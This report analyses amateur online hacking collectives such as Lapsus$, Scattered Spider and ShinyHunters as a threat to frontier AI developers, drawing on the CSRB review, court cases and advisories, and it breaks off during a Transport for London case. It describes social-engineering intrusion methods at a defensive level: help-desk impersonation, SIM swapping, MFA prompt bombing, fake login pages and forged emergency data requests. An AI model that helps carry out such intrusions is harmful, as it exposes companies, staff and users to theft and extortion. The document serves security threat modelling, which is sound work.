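# Amateur online collectives as a threat to frontier AI security

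## Who are these groups, and what is a threat model?

An amateur online collective is a loose group of people who meet in chat channels or forums and break into computer systems together. It has no fixed membership, and no employer or state backs it. "Amateur" refers to how the group is organised; some members are highly skilled, and many make money from hacking. Since 2021 such groups, many of them with teenage members, have broken into technology companies, retailers, casino operators and government agencies. They have also broken into AI developers. In April 2026 a private group on the chat service Discord used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

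These groups have little money and rarely any exotic technology, yet they breach organizations that often spend heavily on security. The fullest official account of one such group is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), written by a panel of US officials and private-sector experts. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, several of them juveniles. The Board found the group's attacks "consistently effective" against some of the best-defended companies in the world, and it found no use of novel zero-days.

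Lapsus$ broke into companies largely by deceiving employees, taking over phone numbers, and buying working passwords from other criminals. Those companies could not blame a zero-day, which is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. A zero-day is a fairly comfortable explanation for a break-in, because finding or buying one can be expensive and a company can do little about a flaw nobody has told it about.

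Later groups have not kept entirely to this pattern. *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, the security firm Sekoia's October 2026 history of another group, includes a zero-day in Oracle's PeopleSoft software among the group's recent methods. But Sekoia also found that each year ShinyHunters broke in by whatever method was easiest to use on many victims at once. One year, it targeted customer accounts at the data-storage company Snowflake that lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A group that works this way does not need a zero-day until it runs out of easier ways in.

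### How a collective differs from other attackers

Most of these groups draw members from the Com, short for "the Community", a mostly English-speaking network of chat groups. In a public warning, the FBI (2025) estimated that thousands of people identify as current or recent members. Members are typically between 11 and 25 years old. The FBI divides the Com into three overlapping parts: Hacker Com, which breaks into computers; Extortion Com, which mainly exploits children; and In Real Life Com, which focuses on physical violence. People move between them. Crews form around a shared interest or goal, recruit people whose skills they need, and split up when it suits them. Because the Com is more a scene than an organisation, nobody can negotiate with it or shut it down by arresting a leader.

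A ransomware gang is closer to a business. It uses software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, and established gangs lease that software to affiliates for a share of the takings. Lapsus$, by contrast, demanded payments but rarely followed up. Hacktivists attack for a political cause and choose their targets to suit it. A lone hacker has to do everything alone, whereas a collective can pair someone who is persuasive on the phone with someone who knows cloud systems. State actors are a government's own hackers or spies, or people working under its direction. They have salaries and assigned tasks, and they can stay hidden inside a network for years. The Board received no evidence tying Lapsus$ to any state.

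None of these distinctions is clear-cut, and financial motives blur them most. In a companion notice on Hacker Com, the FBI named cryptocurrency theft as the primary motive of many Com members and linked some of them to ransomware services. Scattered Spider, one of the best-known Com groups, has used ransomware itself, according to FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory the two US agencies and their foreign partners updated in July 2025. Relations with established ransomware gangs can also be hostile. Journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site, KrebsOnSecurity, that members of ShinyHunters extorted the Russian ransomware group Cl0p in September 2026.

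A single member can fit several of these categories. In November 2025 KrebsOnSecurity (2025) interviewed "Rey", a 15-year-old administrator of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters who had just released a new ransomware service under the group's name. Rey had earlier helped run the website on which the ransomware gang Hellcat leaked its victims' data. Before that, an account that Krebs traced to Rey had defaced websites with pro-Palestinian messages.

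Motive and income are therefore poor tests of whether a group is an amateur collective. A better test is whether anyone outside the group gives it orders or pays its members a wage.

### From Lapsus$ to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters

Lapsus$ appeared in the second half of 2021, with members mainly in Britain and Brazil. By some accounts they came from two earlier groups, Cyberteam and Recursion Team. Criminals who break into companies usually avoid publicity, but Lapsus$ ran a public Telegram channel where its tens of thousands of followers could vote on whom to attack next. The last message observers saw on the channel dates from 30 March 2022, but the Cyber Safety Review Board traced the group's attacks up to late 2022.

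Scattered Spider became known in the summer of 2022 for deceptive text messages that got it into at least a dozen major technology companies, and its members stole tens of millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency from investors, as KrebsOnSecurity reported after one of them admitted his part. In September 2025, British and US prosecutors charged a 19-year-old alleged member. He is accused of a role in the 2023 break-ins at the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars, and in ransom attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op.

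ShinyHunters has existed since 2020, longer than either group, and takes its name from Pokémon players who search for rare colour variants. It specialises in stolen databases. In May 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), it began phoning employees of companies that keep their customer records with the software firm Salesforce and tricking them into connecting a malicious app. The callers took more than a billion records this way. By the autumn of 2026, the FBI had tied over 140 break-ins and at least $70 million in ransoms to the group, according to *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026). By then the group's founders had been convicted, but it was still operating. Dutch police arrested another suspected member, aged 24, on 15 September 2026. The following week, ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into the FBI's jobs website, according to *Dutch police arrest a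 suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (Corder, 2026).

On 8 August 2025, people claiming to belong to Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters opened a joint Telegram channel. It lasted four days, according to ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, but the combined name remained in use. By October, the operators of a website called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters were threatening to publish the Salesforce data of more than three dozen companies, including Toyota, FedEx and Disney.

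Calling this a merger probably overstates it. Melnyk, who tracks the group for the security firm Trustwave, prefers "federated alliance" in *Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters* and describes a service that lets outside criminals use the three famous names to frighten their own victims. The Hacker News' *A Cybercrime Merger Like No Other* (2025), which also draws on Trustwave's findings, makes it clearer that affiliates join to borrow a reputation. A victim who receives a demand from Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters may therefore be dealing with someone who had nothing to do with the earlier attacks.

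### Why the names are unreliable

Overlapping membership makes it hard to say which group did what. For example, the 19-year-old accused of Scattered Spider's attacks was allegedly also a key member of Lapsus$.

Security firms add to the confusion. Their analysts rarely know who carried out a break-in, so they group together break-ins that share servers, tools and habits, and give each cluster a label. Firms have different customers and see different evidence, so they group the break-ins differently. The FBI and CISA list six other names for Scattered Spider: UNC3944, Scatter Swine, Oktapus, Octo Tempest, Storm-0875 and Muddled Libra. The Cyber Safety Review Board, however, lists "0ktapus" as a separate group. Google alone has used at least three labels for the activity of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, each beginning with "UNC", for "uncategorised".

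Careful reporters have the same trouble. KrebsOnSecurity has attributed the May 2025 Salesforce campaign in two ways, neither of them exactly wrong. In October 2025 it credited ShinyHunters, and seven weeks later it credited members of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a name that did not exist until August.

The groups' own claims are weak evidence of who carried out an attack or how much was stolen. After a break-in at the software company Red Hat in 2025, a previously unknown group called Crimson Collective claimed responsibility, and Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters did the same several days later. The same month, news of a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite first appeared on the Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters website, along with scripts for exploiting it. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's security arm, attributed the first use of the flaw, two months earlier, to another group, Cl0p. Sekoia found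 that ShinyHunters has repeatedly announced bigger thefts than its victims later confirmed.

Other people simply adopt a famous name. On 9 September 2026, someone calling themselves "LAPSUS$ Group" announced a comeback, described the group's retirement as "a temporary diversion born of pure boredom", and started a public countdown to a first leak. The announcement thanked TeamPCP, a newer group, for its "sacrifice". Thirteen days earlier, Australian police had announced the arrest of two suspected TeamPCP members, aged 21 and 23 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). The message carried a cryptographic signature, but this proves only that the holder of a certain key signed it. The signature would link the author to the Lapsus$ of 2021 only if that group had used the same key.

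Dataminr's *LAPSUS$ Group Returns by Challenging Federal Law Enforcement* (2026) warns readers not to assume that the group now using the LAPSUS$ name is the original one. But the same brief gives this group the alias DEV-0537, Microsoft's 2022 label for the original. If a security firm can confuse the names within one brief, a company relying on news reports is unlikely to keep them straight. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) uses safer wording. It refers to "ShinyHunters-branded" extortion and several associated clusters of attackers, which leaves open who the attackers are.

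The Cyber Safety Review Board studied "this class of threat actors" by the methods its members shared, and did not try to attribute particular attacks to Lapsus$ conclusively. This approach is also the sensible one for a company planning its defences. The company can know in advance how callers from such groups behave, but it will seldom know whether a particular caller belongs to Scattered Spider, and knowing would hardly change what its help desk should do.

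### The parts of a threat model

Security planners use a threat model to set out what an organisation wants to protect (the asset), from whom (the attacker), how the attacker could reach it (the route), and what harm its loss would cause (the consequence).

A breach at Discord in September 2025 illustrates the parts of a threat model. The assets included images of government identity documents, which users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. ShinyHunters claimed to be the attacker. The route was an outside company that handled Discord's customer service, so stronger protection of Discord's own servers would not have closed it. The consequence was that extortionists who threaten to publish stolen data obtained some users' names, email addresses and identity documents.

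Changing one part of a threat model can change others. A foreign intelligence service with the same documents might have told nobody and used them for years to identify people who post under false names. Discord would have received no extortion demand to alert it, and the harm would have fallen on a few people it might never have learned about. The asset is the same in both cases, but the defender would have to look for different signs and prepare for different damage.

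Defences against the strongest attackers stop weaker ones only if they also cover the routes the weaker ones use, so ranking attackers by strength does not replace a threat model. RAND, a US research institute, has such a ranking for AI security, with amateurs at the bottom of five classes. The Cyber Safety Review Board reasoned along similar lines when it asked how companies that fell to Lapsus$ could expect to withstand states. But a ranking does not reveal the gap at a company that has spent its budget on detecting zero-days and lets its help desk reset a password for anyone who sounds convincing.

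### What an AI company has to protect

A frontier AI developer, meaning one that builds the most capable models, has the usual corporate secrets and a few unusual ones.

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, retrain it for other purposes, sell it or post it online.
- Some models are restricted: the developer offers them only to selected users because of what they can do. An intruder with a working login can put such a model to use, for instance to search for software flaws, until the developer notices and cuts off the account.
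- Algorithmic know-how and source code would save a competitor research time and computing costs. Code can also reveal weaknesses in the developer's systems, and sometimes contains passwords that someone forgot to remove.
- Training data could help a rival build its own model, or expose private and licensed material. An intruder who can alter the data, and not just copy it, might plant hidden behaviour in a future model.
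- Staff and customer records serve for extortion and for impersonating employees. Customers' conversations with a chatbot may contain their own business secrets or medical details.

These assets differ in how much a collective could do with them. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, fill two terabytes, and running the model at a useful speed takes specialised, expensive chips. A group of teenagers is unlikely to own such chips, but it could post the weights online without them, and nobody could then recall the copies. Using a stolen login to a restricted model requires none of this hardware because the model runs on the developer's computers, but the developer can revoke the login within minutes of discovering the theft.

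Staff records look like the least important of the five targets. Part of the harm from their theft is indirect, because attackers can use a staff directory to reach the other four. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider's callers collect personal details about an employee before they phone the help desk posing as that employee.

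## What did the US government's review of Lapsus$ find?

Much of what the public knows about how an amateur online collective works comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's study of Lapsus$. President Biden created the Board in 2021 to examine major cyber incidents and publish the lessons. Its chair, Robert Silvers, was an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, and its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a vice president for security engineering at Google. The Lapsus$ study was the Board's second review. The Board finished it in July 2023, and the department published it in August.

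### How the Board gathered its evidence

The Board gathered information from nearly 40 organisations and individuals through interviews and written answers, and drew on about 130 public sources. It contacted twelve organisations that attackers had targeted. Six took part, four declined and two never replied. The Board also consulted 28 other bodies for their expertise, including police forces, regulators and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Mandiant. Microsoft was one of these 28, although Lapsus$ had published what appeared to be Microsoft's source code.

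The Board had no power to compel anyone to testify. In their foreword, the chair and deputy chair regretted that some known victims had not taken part. They urged Congress to give the Board a limited subpoena power.

Victims who cooperated could remain anonymous. The Board named an organisation only if the organisation agreed or had already been named in a news article or indictment. But the Board often wrote "a technology company" and footnoted the same sentence with a news story that had the company's name in the headline.

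Many other footnotes read "Cybersecurity Company, CSRB Meeting", which means that an unnamed firm told the Board something in private. Outsiders cannot check these claims or tell whether two of them came from the same firm.

Researchers could not reliably distinguish Lapsus$ from related groups, so the Board studied those groups too. They included Yanluowang, a ransomware affiliate group with reported ties to Lapsus$ members, and Nwgen Team, which split off from Lapsus$ in mid-2022. The wider scope makes it harder to tell what a group of eight to ten people can do, because many of the techniques the Board catalogued may have been used by another group rather than Lapsus$.

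### What the attackers did once inside

The Board reported that Lapsus$ attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies. Once inside, the attackers often searched the victim's files for passwords that would give them more access. In various break-ins, they found administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet, keys to an Amazon cloud account in Slack messages, and privileged login details in a script on a badly configured shared drive. Security logs show little difference between an administrator and an intruder using that administrator's password.

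Some of Lapsus$'s work took technical skill. One security company told the Board that an estimated 40 to 60% of the group's compromises involved exploiting Active Directory. This is Microsoft's directory of user accounts and computers, which many organisations use to decide who may log in to what, so an intruder who controls it can reach most of the network. The estimate is rough, and the Board did not give the number of cases behind it. Still, it suggests that these groups can do more than deceive people. After tricking a help desk into giving them access, intruders still need to find a way around the corporate network.

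Researchers saw the attackers exploit only software flaws that were publicly known and had fixes available, so the victims could have fixed them. The Board's finding about zero-days does not prove that nobody in these groups ever had one.

### What they took

The Board warned that its list of thefts combined press reports, authorised disclosures and the attackers' own claims. The names in this table come from news reports the Board cited.

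| Victim | What the attackers took | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company (Microsoft) | Source code for over 250 projects | about 37 GB |
| Technology company (Globant) | Source code, project documents and administrator passwords | 70 GB |
| Technology company (Samsung) | Source code | 190 GB |
| Telecommunications provider (Vodafone) | Source code | 200 GB, by the attackers' claim |
| Games company (Electronic Arts) | Source code and development tools | 750 GB |
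| Technology company (Nvidia) | Proprietary information and two code-signing certificates | 1 TB by the attackers' claim, of which they released about 150 GB |
| Non-US government agency (Brazil's health ministry) | Data including a COVID-19 database, which the attackers also deleted | 50 TB |
| Telecommunications provider (no name given) | Corporate and customer information | over 10 PB |

The last figure, ten petabytes, is hard to believe. Copying that much data over a 10-gigabit line would take about three months, running nonstop at full speed. The Board took the number from a security firm's report on criminal activity online. It most likely describes how much data the intruders could reach rather than how much they took.

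The smaller figures are more believable, and they matter more to an AI developer. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which is more than was taken in most of the thefts in the table but only twice what Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Nvidia. Copying them over an ordinary, unthrottled one-gigabit line would take about four and a half hours, so size alone would not keep a group like this from stealing a model.

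The attackers also did damage beyond copying data. The attack on the Brazilian ministry took down its website and the systems that issued digital vaccination certificates. In other attacks, whole sets of virtual machines and storage were deleted from victims' cloud accounts. Lapsus$ liked to join the channels where a victim's security staff were discussing the attack, and once took over a shared screen and deleted resources while the staff watched. People loosely connected to these groups also published security researchers' personal details, and some made false emergency calls that sent armed police to the homes of researchers or their families.

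The Board could not establish how much money the attacks earned. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence of anyone paying Lapsus$ a ransom and knew of no sales of stolen data. Other experts said they had seen victims pay. Both accounts could be true if some companies paid without telling the police, which the FBI did not rule out.

### The three-stage attack of January 2022

The Board singled out one break-in as a case study. In January 2022 an attacker took over the computer of a support worker at a contractor that handled customer support for other companies. This gave the attacker the worker's access to one client's internal support tools. That client was itself a service provider, and the attacker's real targets were its customers.

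The provider was Okta, which runs login systems that other companies' employees use to reach their email, files and code. The Board did not name Okta in its text, but it cited the company's own account of the break-in in a footnote. Okta's customers learned of the break-in two months later, after Lapsus$ posted screenshots of its access.

Each of these arrangements made business sense. Okta gave the contractor's staff access so they could answer questions from Okta's customers. The customers trusted Okta because they had hired it to manage their logins. Most of them had probably never heard of the contractor, and they had no way to inspect its computers. As in the Discord breach, a customer could not have blocked this route by protecting its own servers better.

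This is only one case, but the Board found that the attackers had targeted several outsourcing contractors to reach their clients.

An AI developer can be in either of the last two places in such a chain. It is the customer if it buys login or support software from another company, and the provider if its own support contractors can open its users' accounts. The provider role is easier to overlook, because an attacker who compromises a contractor's laptop could reach users' conversations even if the developer's weights and research code are secure.

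### The Nvidia theft

Nvidia designs the processors on which most developers train large AI models. In February 2022 Lapsus$ broke into the company, claimed to have taken a terabyte of data, and threatened to publish it. According to the Board, the group demanded an update that would remove Nvidia's limit on using its graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. An attacker interested in AI might instead have kept quiet and looked for chip designs.

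After the extortion failed, Lapsus$ offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the buyer's proceeds. The Board never learned whether anyone bought it.

After the group released the files, someone used two code-signing certificates among them to sign malware, so that it appeared to come from Nvidia. Computers use these certificates to recognise that a program comes from a particular maker. Research stolen from an AI company could likewise be dangerous even if the teenagers who took it didn't know what to do with it. They may only want attention or faster cryptocurrency mining, but others could use whatever they publish to do harm.

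The evidence for this theft is stronger than for most of the others. Nvidia's senior director for software product security described the attack in a British court and presented a company report that linked it to Lapsus$. But the figure of a full terabyte comes from the group itself.

### The case of Arion Kurtaj

The court was hearing the case of Arion Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxfordshire whom prosecutors described as a leading figure in Lapsus$. Most of the detail here comes from the Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025). Three psychiatrists agreed that Kurtaj had autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the trial judge found him unfit to plead. The jury therefore had to decide only whether he had done what the charges described, not whether he was guilty of a crime. In August 2023 it found that he had, on all twelve counts.

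He was 16 or 17 at the time. Some of the earliest acts were against BT/EE, a British phone company. The group moved more than 900 phone numbers to digital SIM cards that it controlled, spread them over 29 handsets, and used them to get into customers' online accounts. Customers lost money and cryptocurrency, which gave the group a source of income whether or not the companies paid.

Police arrested Kurtaj on 24 January 2022 and seized his phones and laptops. They arrested him again on 30 March. He spent the following months on bail, under an order not to have a smartphone.

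In September, while still on bail, he broke into the payments company Revolut and accessed the information of about 5,000 customers, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported from the trial. Two days later he attacked Uber, causing nearly $3 million in damage, according to prosecutors. He then attacked Rockstar Games, the developer of *Grand Theft Auto*, and sent all its staff a Slack message threatening to release the source code of the next game in the series. The hackers also published footage from the unfinished game, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Court Concludes Teenager Behind Huge Hacking Campaign*.

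Police arrested him for a third time on 22 September and took an iPhone from him. Prosecutors argued that he had been attacking Rockstar moments before the officers entered the room.

The Rockstar hack is not proof of what one teenager with a phone can do alone, because he may have had help. Insurance Journal called the September attacks a "solo" spree, but according to the Court of Appeal, every charge except the one about refusing to give police his PIN alleged that he had acted with others, some of them unknown. The jury's finding does not establish how much of the work he did himself, or whose tools and stolen passwords he started with.

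The court sent Kurtaj to a secure hospital under a restricted order with no time limit. A co-defendant about a year younger, whom the jury convicted of five offences, received a youth rehabilitation order with 18 months of supervision, according to the City of London Police.

In September 2025 the Court of Appeal agreed with Kurtaj's lawyers that the jury should not have heard about his guilty pleas in an earlier hacking case, because he may have been unfit to plead then too. The judges still dismissed his appeal because they considered the remaining evidence "very strong".

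The trial is a useful check on the Board's work because the court handled evidence so differently. The Board took private briefings and declined to say who had done what. In court, a witness from each of five companies (BT/EE, Nvidia, Revolut, Uber and Rockstar) gave evidence that the defence could challenge, and the jury had to be sure before it linked a named person to the attacks. There is therefore stronger evidence about the attacks on these five companies than the Board's report alone provides.

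### The attacks that failed

The Board described the attacks as "consistently effective", but its evidence cannot show how often they succeeded. The Board chose its twelve organisations from those that had already disclosed an attack, and a company that turns an attacker away has little reason to announce it. Nobody counted the attempts. The evidence is compatible with, for example, fifty successes in a hundred attempts, which would mean that large companies' defences were close to useless against these attackers, or fifty in five thousand, which would mean that the defences nearly always held.

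For a single company, the difference is smaller than it looks because attackers can keep trying. An attempt may take little more than a few phone calls or text messages, and they can return the next day with a different story. Even if a good help desk stops 99 out of 100 of these callers, the one it misses may still cause a breach.

The Board did record some failures by the attackers. At least once, attackers announced publicly that they were inside a company while still stealing its data, and the company cut off their access. In another case, Lapsus$ got into a US phone company's systems and tried to take over accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department staff, but extra protections on those accounts stopped it. The evidence for this second failure is screenshots that members shared in a private chat, which the journalist Brian Krebs saw and reported on.

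These two failures are not equally useful to defenders, because other organisations can copy the extra protections but can't rely on attackers to boast. A state actor would be unlikely to make that mistake, and a slightly more patient group of teenagers could avoid it too. The Board also judged that organisations with several layers of defence held up best. That finding is even more useful, though it rests on the same small and self-selected group of victims.

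The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) cites attacks in September 2023, the month after the Lapsus$ report was published, as a sign that the report's findings were timely. Those attacks do suggest that the methods still worked. But they are only more examples of success, so they don't help establish the number of attempts, which is still unknown.

The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that Lapsus$ and similar groups got into some of the world's best-defended companies with "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques" (Joyce, 2023). Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board while he was director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, wrote this in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks*, a few weeks after the review's release. A handful of solid cases is enough to establish this conclusion, and the Board and the British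 court together provide more than that.

### The end of the Board

The Board completed one more review, on a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. It then began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese state that had broken into nine US telecommunications companies, but never finished. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. His memo did not name the Board, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*, but its members also lost their seats.

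One of them said that the Salt Typhoon review had still been in its early stages, and that the Board had needed a few years to learn how to run an investigation. Katie Moussouris, who had worked on the Lapsus$ review and left the Board in 2024, expected that any new members would have to start from scratch. Both spoke to the news site Axios for *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

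No government study of comparable depth appears to have followed the Lapsus$ review. The FBI and CISA's advisory on Scattered Spider describes that group's methods well, but it was written to warn defenders and does not examine what happened at particular victims. Most of what is known about later groups therefore comes from indictments, journalists and the security firms that sell protection against them.

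In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress made two proposals for a new board. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, September 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill, which would set up a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Unlike the old Board when it studied Lapsus$, the new one could subpoena witnesses, so victims could not simply decline to take part, and it would investigate "near misses", or attacks narrowly averted. Including these would begin to correct the bias towards successful attacks.

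But Markey's board would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. It apparently wouldn't investigate people who talk their way into an AI developer and copy its files, unless the break-in led to such an attack. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a second bill. Both bills remain proposals. Meanwhile, Johnson notes that when AI companies' own models break into someone else's systems, the companies largely control the investigation and decide how much of it to publish.

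## How do outsiders get staff to let them in?

The break-ins from 2021 and 2022 that the Cyber Safety Review Board studied followed much the same steps as the new ones by Scattered Spider that the FBI was still investigating in June 2025. The attackers find out who works at a company and how it handles lost passwords. They deceive an employee by phone or message and take over a login. Then they search the company's files for logins with more access and use those to go further. The employee doesn't have to be careless, and many of the people deceived worked for technology companies.

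### Research on the staff

The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider's members read company websites, business directories and social media to work out employees' roles. They also use commercial search tools and databases that other hackers have leaked. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers also collected employees' profile pictures and tricked people into describing how their company responds to a crisis.

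Little of this information is secret, and an employee who puts a job title on a public profile has done nothing wrong. The failure is in the company's identity check. If a help desk asks callers for their date of birth, manager's name or employee number, it is mostly testing whether they have done their research. An impostor with a leaked database may do better than the real employee, who probably hasn't memorized their employee number.

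Some attackers forge emergency data requests to get details that are not public. US law lets a technology company hand over a user's details without waiting for a court order when the police believe that someone's life is in danger. The forgers send their requests from hacked police and government email accounts, sometimes adding an official crest. The Board learned that researchers were tracking at least 112 internet domains, some belonging to police forces, from which attackers had sent such requests. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that one seller of forged requests, Thalha Jubair, was 15 years old. At 18, he helped attack Transport for London.

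An employee who opens a forged emergency request for user data must quickly decide whether to risk a death by refusing or a breach of privacy by complying. The obvious check is whether the email came from a real police address, but a forged request sent from a hacked police account passes it. The company is therefore only as secure as the least secure police mailbox whose requests it accepts. An AI developer that stores users' chatbot conversations is vulnerable to the same trick.

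### Calls to and from the help desk

An attacker may phone an employee, claim to be from the help desk, and ask for a login code or talk the employee into installing remote-support software. An attacker may also phone the help desk, claim to be an employee, and ask for a new password.

Scattered Spider often makes several calls to get a help desk to reset one person's password. The FBI and CISA found that the attackers use the first calls only to learn what the help desk requires before it will reset a password. They then phone the help desk and other employees to collect those details for one particular person, and only then ask for the reset. Employees who answer the early calls hear a small, ordinary question and have no reason to report it. By the last call, the attacker can answer everything the help desk asks. The attack can succeed even if every employee follows the rules, because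 nobody sees the calls together.

Help-desk work makes this harder to resist. A help desk exists to get locked-out people back to work, and many companies judge its agents by how fast they close requests. Agents can expect a complaint if they turn away a real executive before an important meeting, but they may never find out if they let in an impostor. Nearly all callers are genuine, and genuine callers also forget things and sound stressed.

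Help desk staff who work for an outside contractor have more trouble spotting an impostor than in-house staff do, because they are unlikely to know any of the client's employees by voice. The FBI and CISA describe contracted help desks as one of Scattered Spider's main targets.

### Getting past the second factor

Attackers can often buy a password instead of tricking someone into revealing it. Programs called infostealers copy the passwords saved in a victim's browser, and initial access brokers sell working logins to other criminals. The Board found that some attackers paid these brokers with cryptocurrency stolen from earlier victims. If the infostealer is on an employee's personal computer, the employer's security team may see no sign of it.

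Multi-factor authentication should make a bought password useless, but several common forms of it have failed against these groups.

A code sent by text or phone call proves only that someone controls a phone number, and the phone company decides who that is. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets the victim's number moved to a SIM card in the attacker's phone. Phone companies move numbers every day for customers with new phones, so they can't refuse all such requests. Lapsus$ hijacked the accounts of phone-company employees and contractors, then used the companies' customer-management software to move the numbers itself. Other attackers bribed staff to move numbers for them.

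SIM swapping also became a service. According to US prosecutors, Jubair helped run a Telegram channel whose members phished employees of the big American and British phone companies, then sold number transfers to anyone. Stealing a phone number can be enough to get into an account, because many websites will text a password reset link. A company that texts login codes to its staff therefore relies on phone company employees to recognize the same kind of fraudulent call that its own help desk has to.

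Other companies send a prompt to the employee's phone asking them to approve the login. An attacker who has the password can trigger one prompt after another, sometimes late at night, until the employee taps "Accept". Someone woken by the prompts could easily mistake them for a system fault, and accepting one stops them. The Board found that in a few cases the attacker also sent the employee a chat message, posing as the help desk, and told them to approve the login.

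Fake login pages work against both codes and prompts. The employee enters a password and a code as usual, and the attacker enters both on the real site before the code expires. Scattered Spider became known in 2022 for its text messages. New Jersey prosecutors allege that it used them to steal logins from employees at hundreds of companies. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the campaign led to intrusions and data thefts at more than 130 organisations, including the password manager LastPass and the messaging service Signal. The group's fake pages had web addresses that combined the target's name with a word such as "helpdesk" or the name of the target's login provider. The FBI and CISA have not seen the group use such addresses recently, because it has moved to phone calls aimed at particular people, but they warn that it could use them again.

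A hardware key, a small device that the employee plugs in or taps at login, withstands all three of these methods. When the employee registers it with a website, the key creates a secret for that site's exact address, and the secret never leaves the key. At each login, the site sends a random number, the browser passes the page's real address to the key, and the key signs the number with the secret for that address. A fake page has a different address, so the key has no secret to sign with. The employee has no code to read out to a caller, and the login doesn't depend on the phone company.

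The Board found that organisations using app-based or token-based second factors were "especially resilient". This finding gives hardware keys only rough support, less than the technical argument does, because it also covers other second factors, including some apps that attackers can defeat with repeated prompts.

A hardware key only protects the login. Infostealers also copy cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser that has already logged in, and someone who buys a fresh cookie may be able to skip the login. A key also doesn't help if the help desk will register a new one for a caller. The FBI and CISA found that Scattered Spider's callers get the employee's second factor transferred to a device they control, or register their own device once they are in.

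### Searching the company's own files

The first account that attackers take over often doesn't give them access to what they want, so they read the company's internal documents and messages to find ways to get more access. Lapsus$ and similar groups found passwords in spreadsheets and chat messages. Scattered Spider's members look for internal web pages, instructions for connecting from home, and documents about where the company keeps its passwords. The Board also found attackers using written procedures for getting access to source code.

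Companies write these documents so that new employees can get started without interrupting anyone, and they let all staff read them because granting permission page by page is tedious. This helps an intruder using an employee's account just as much. The control that fails here is the limit on what one ordinary account can see, which is minimal at many companies.

Attackers also use the hijacked account to deceive other employees. A message from a colleague's account in the company chat is more persuasive than a phone call from a stranger, because the recipient assumes the company has already checked who sent it. This lets them reach people with more access than the first victim had.

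Scattered Spider's members stay inside by installing ordinary remote-support programs, which security software may ignore because IT departments use them too. They sometimes create accounts for employees who don't exist, with social media profiles to match. They search chat and email for signs that somebody has noticed them, and they join the security team's discussions, as Lapsus$ did. When they find a login to the company's Snowflake data, they often run thousands of queries immediately, so the company may have little time to react.

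### Twitter, July 2020

On 15 July 2020, posts promoting cryptocurrency appeared on the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and several cryptocurrency companies. A 17-year-old and his accomplices took over the accounts in just 24 hours, according to the National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack* (2020). The New York State Department of Financial Services published a report on its investigation that October.

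The hackers phoned Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT department. According to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*, they directed the employees to a fake login page for the VPN, the connection that lets staff reach a company's network from home. Much of the staff was working from home because of the pandemic, and VPN trouble was common, so an employee with a bad connection might have welcomed a call from IT.

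Some Twitter employees found the hackers' calls odd and reported them. Four others gave the callers their logins, according to FX News Group's article on the regulator's findings. The hackers could keep calling until someone believed them, and the reports didn't stop them in time.

According to CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures*, the regulator criticized Twitter for not tightening security when its staff began to work from home. Twitter had also been without a chief information security officer since December 2019, though it is hard to know whether filling the post would have changed anything by July. The more telling failure is that a few logins were enough for the hackers to reach internal tools that let them control other people's accounts, including a former president's.

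The 2020 Twitter hackers targeted 130 accounts and collected over $118,000 in bitcoin, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Is NYDFS Targeting Social Media for Its Next Round of Cyber Regulations?* (2020). That sum understates what their access was worth. They could post as Barack Obama and used that access to ask for bitcoin, but someone with other aims could have moved markets or caused a panic.

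### Transport for London, August 2024

Between 31 August and 3 September 2024, Jubair and Owen Flowers, who had recently turned 17, broke into the systems of Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport. They acted with others whom the court did not identify. Jubair and Flowers both pleaded guilty on 22 June 2026, the day their trial was due to start, and on 16 July each was sentenced to five and a half years.

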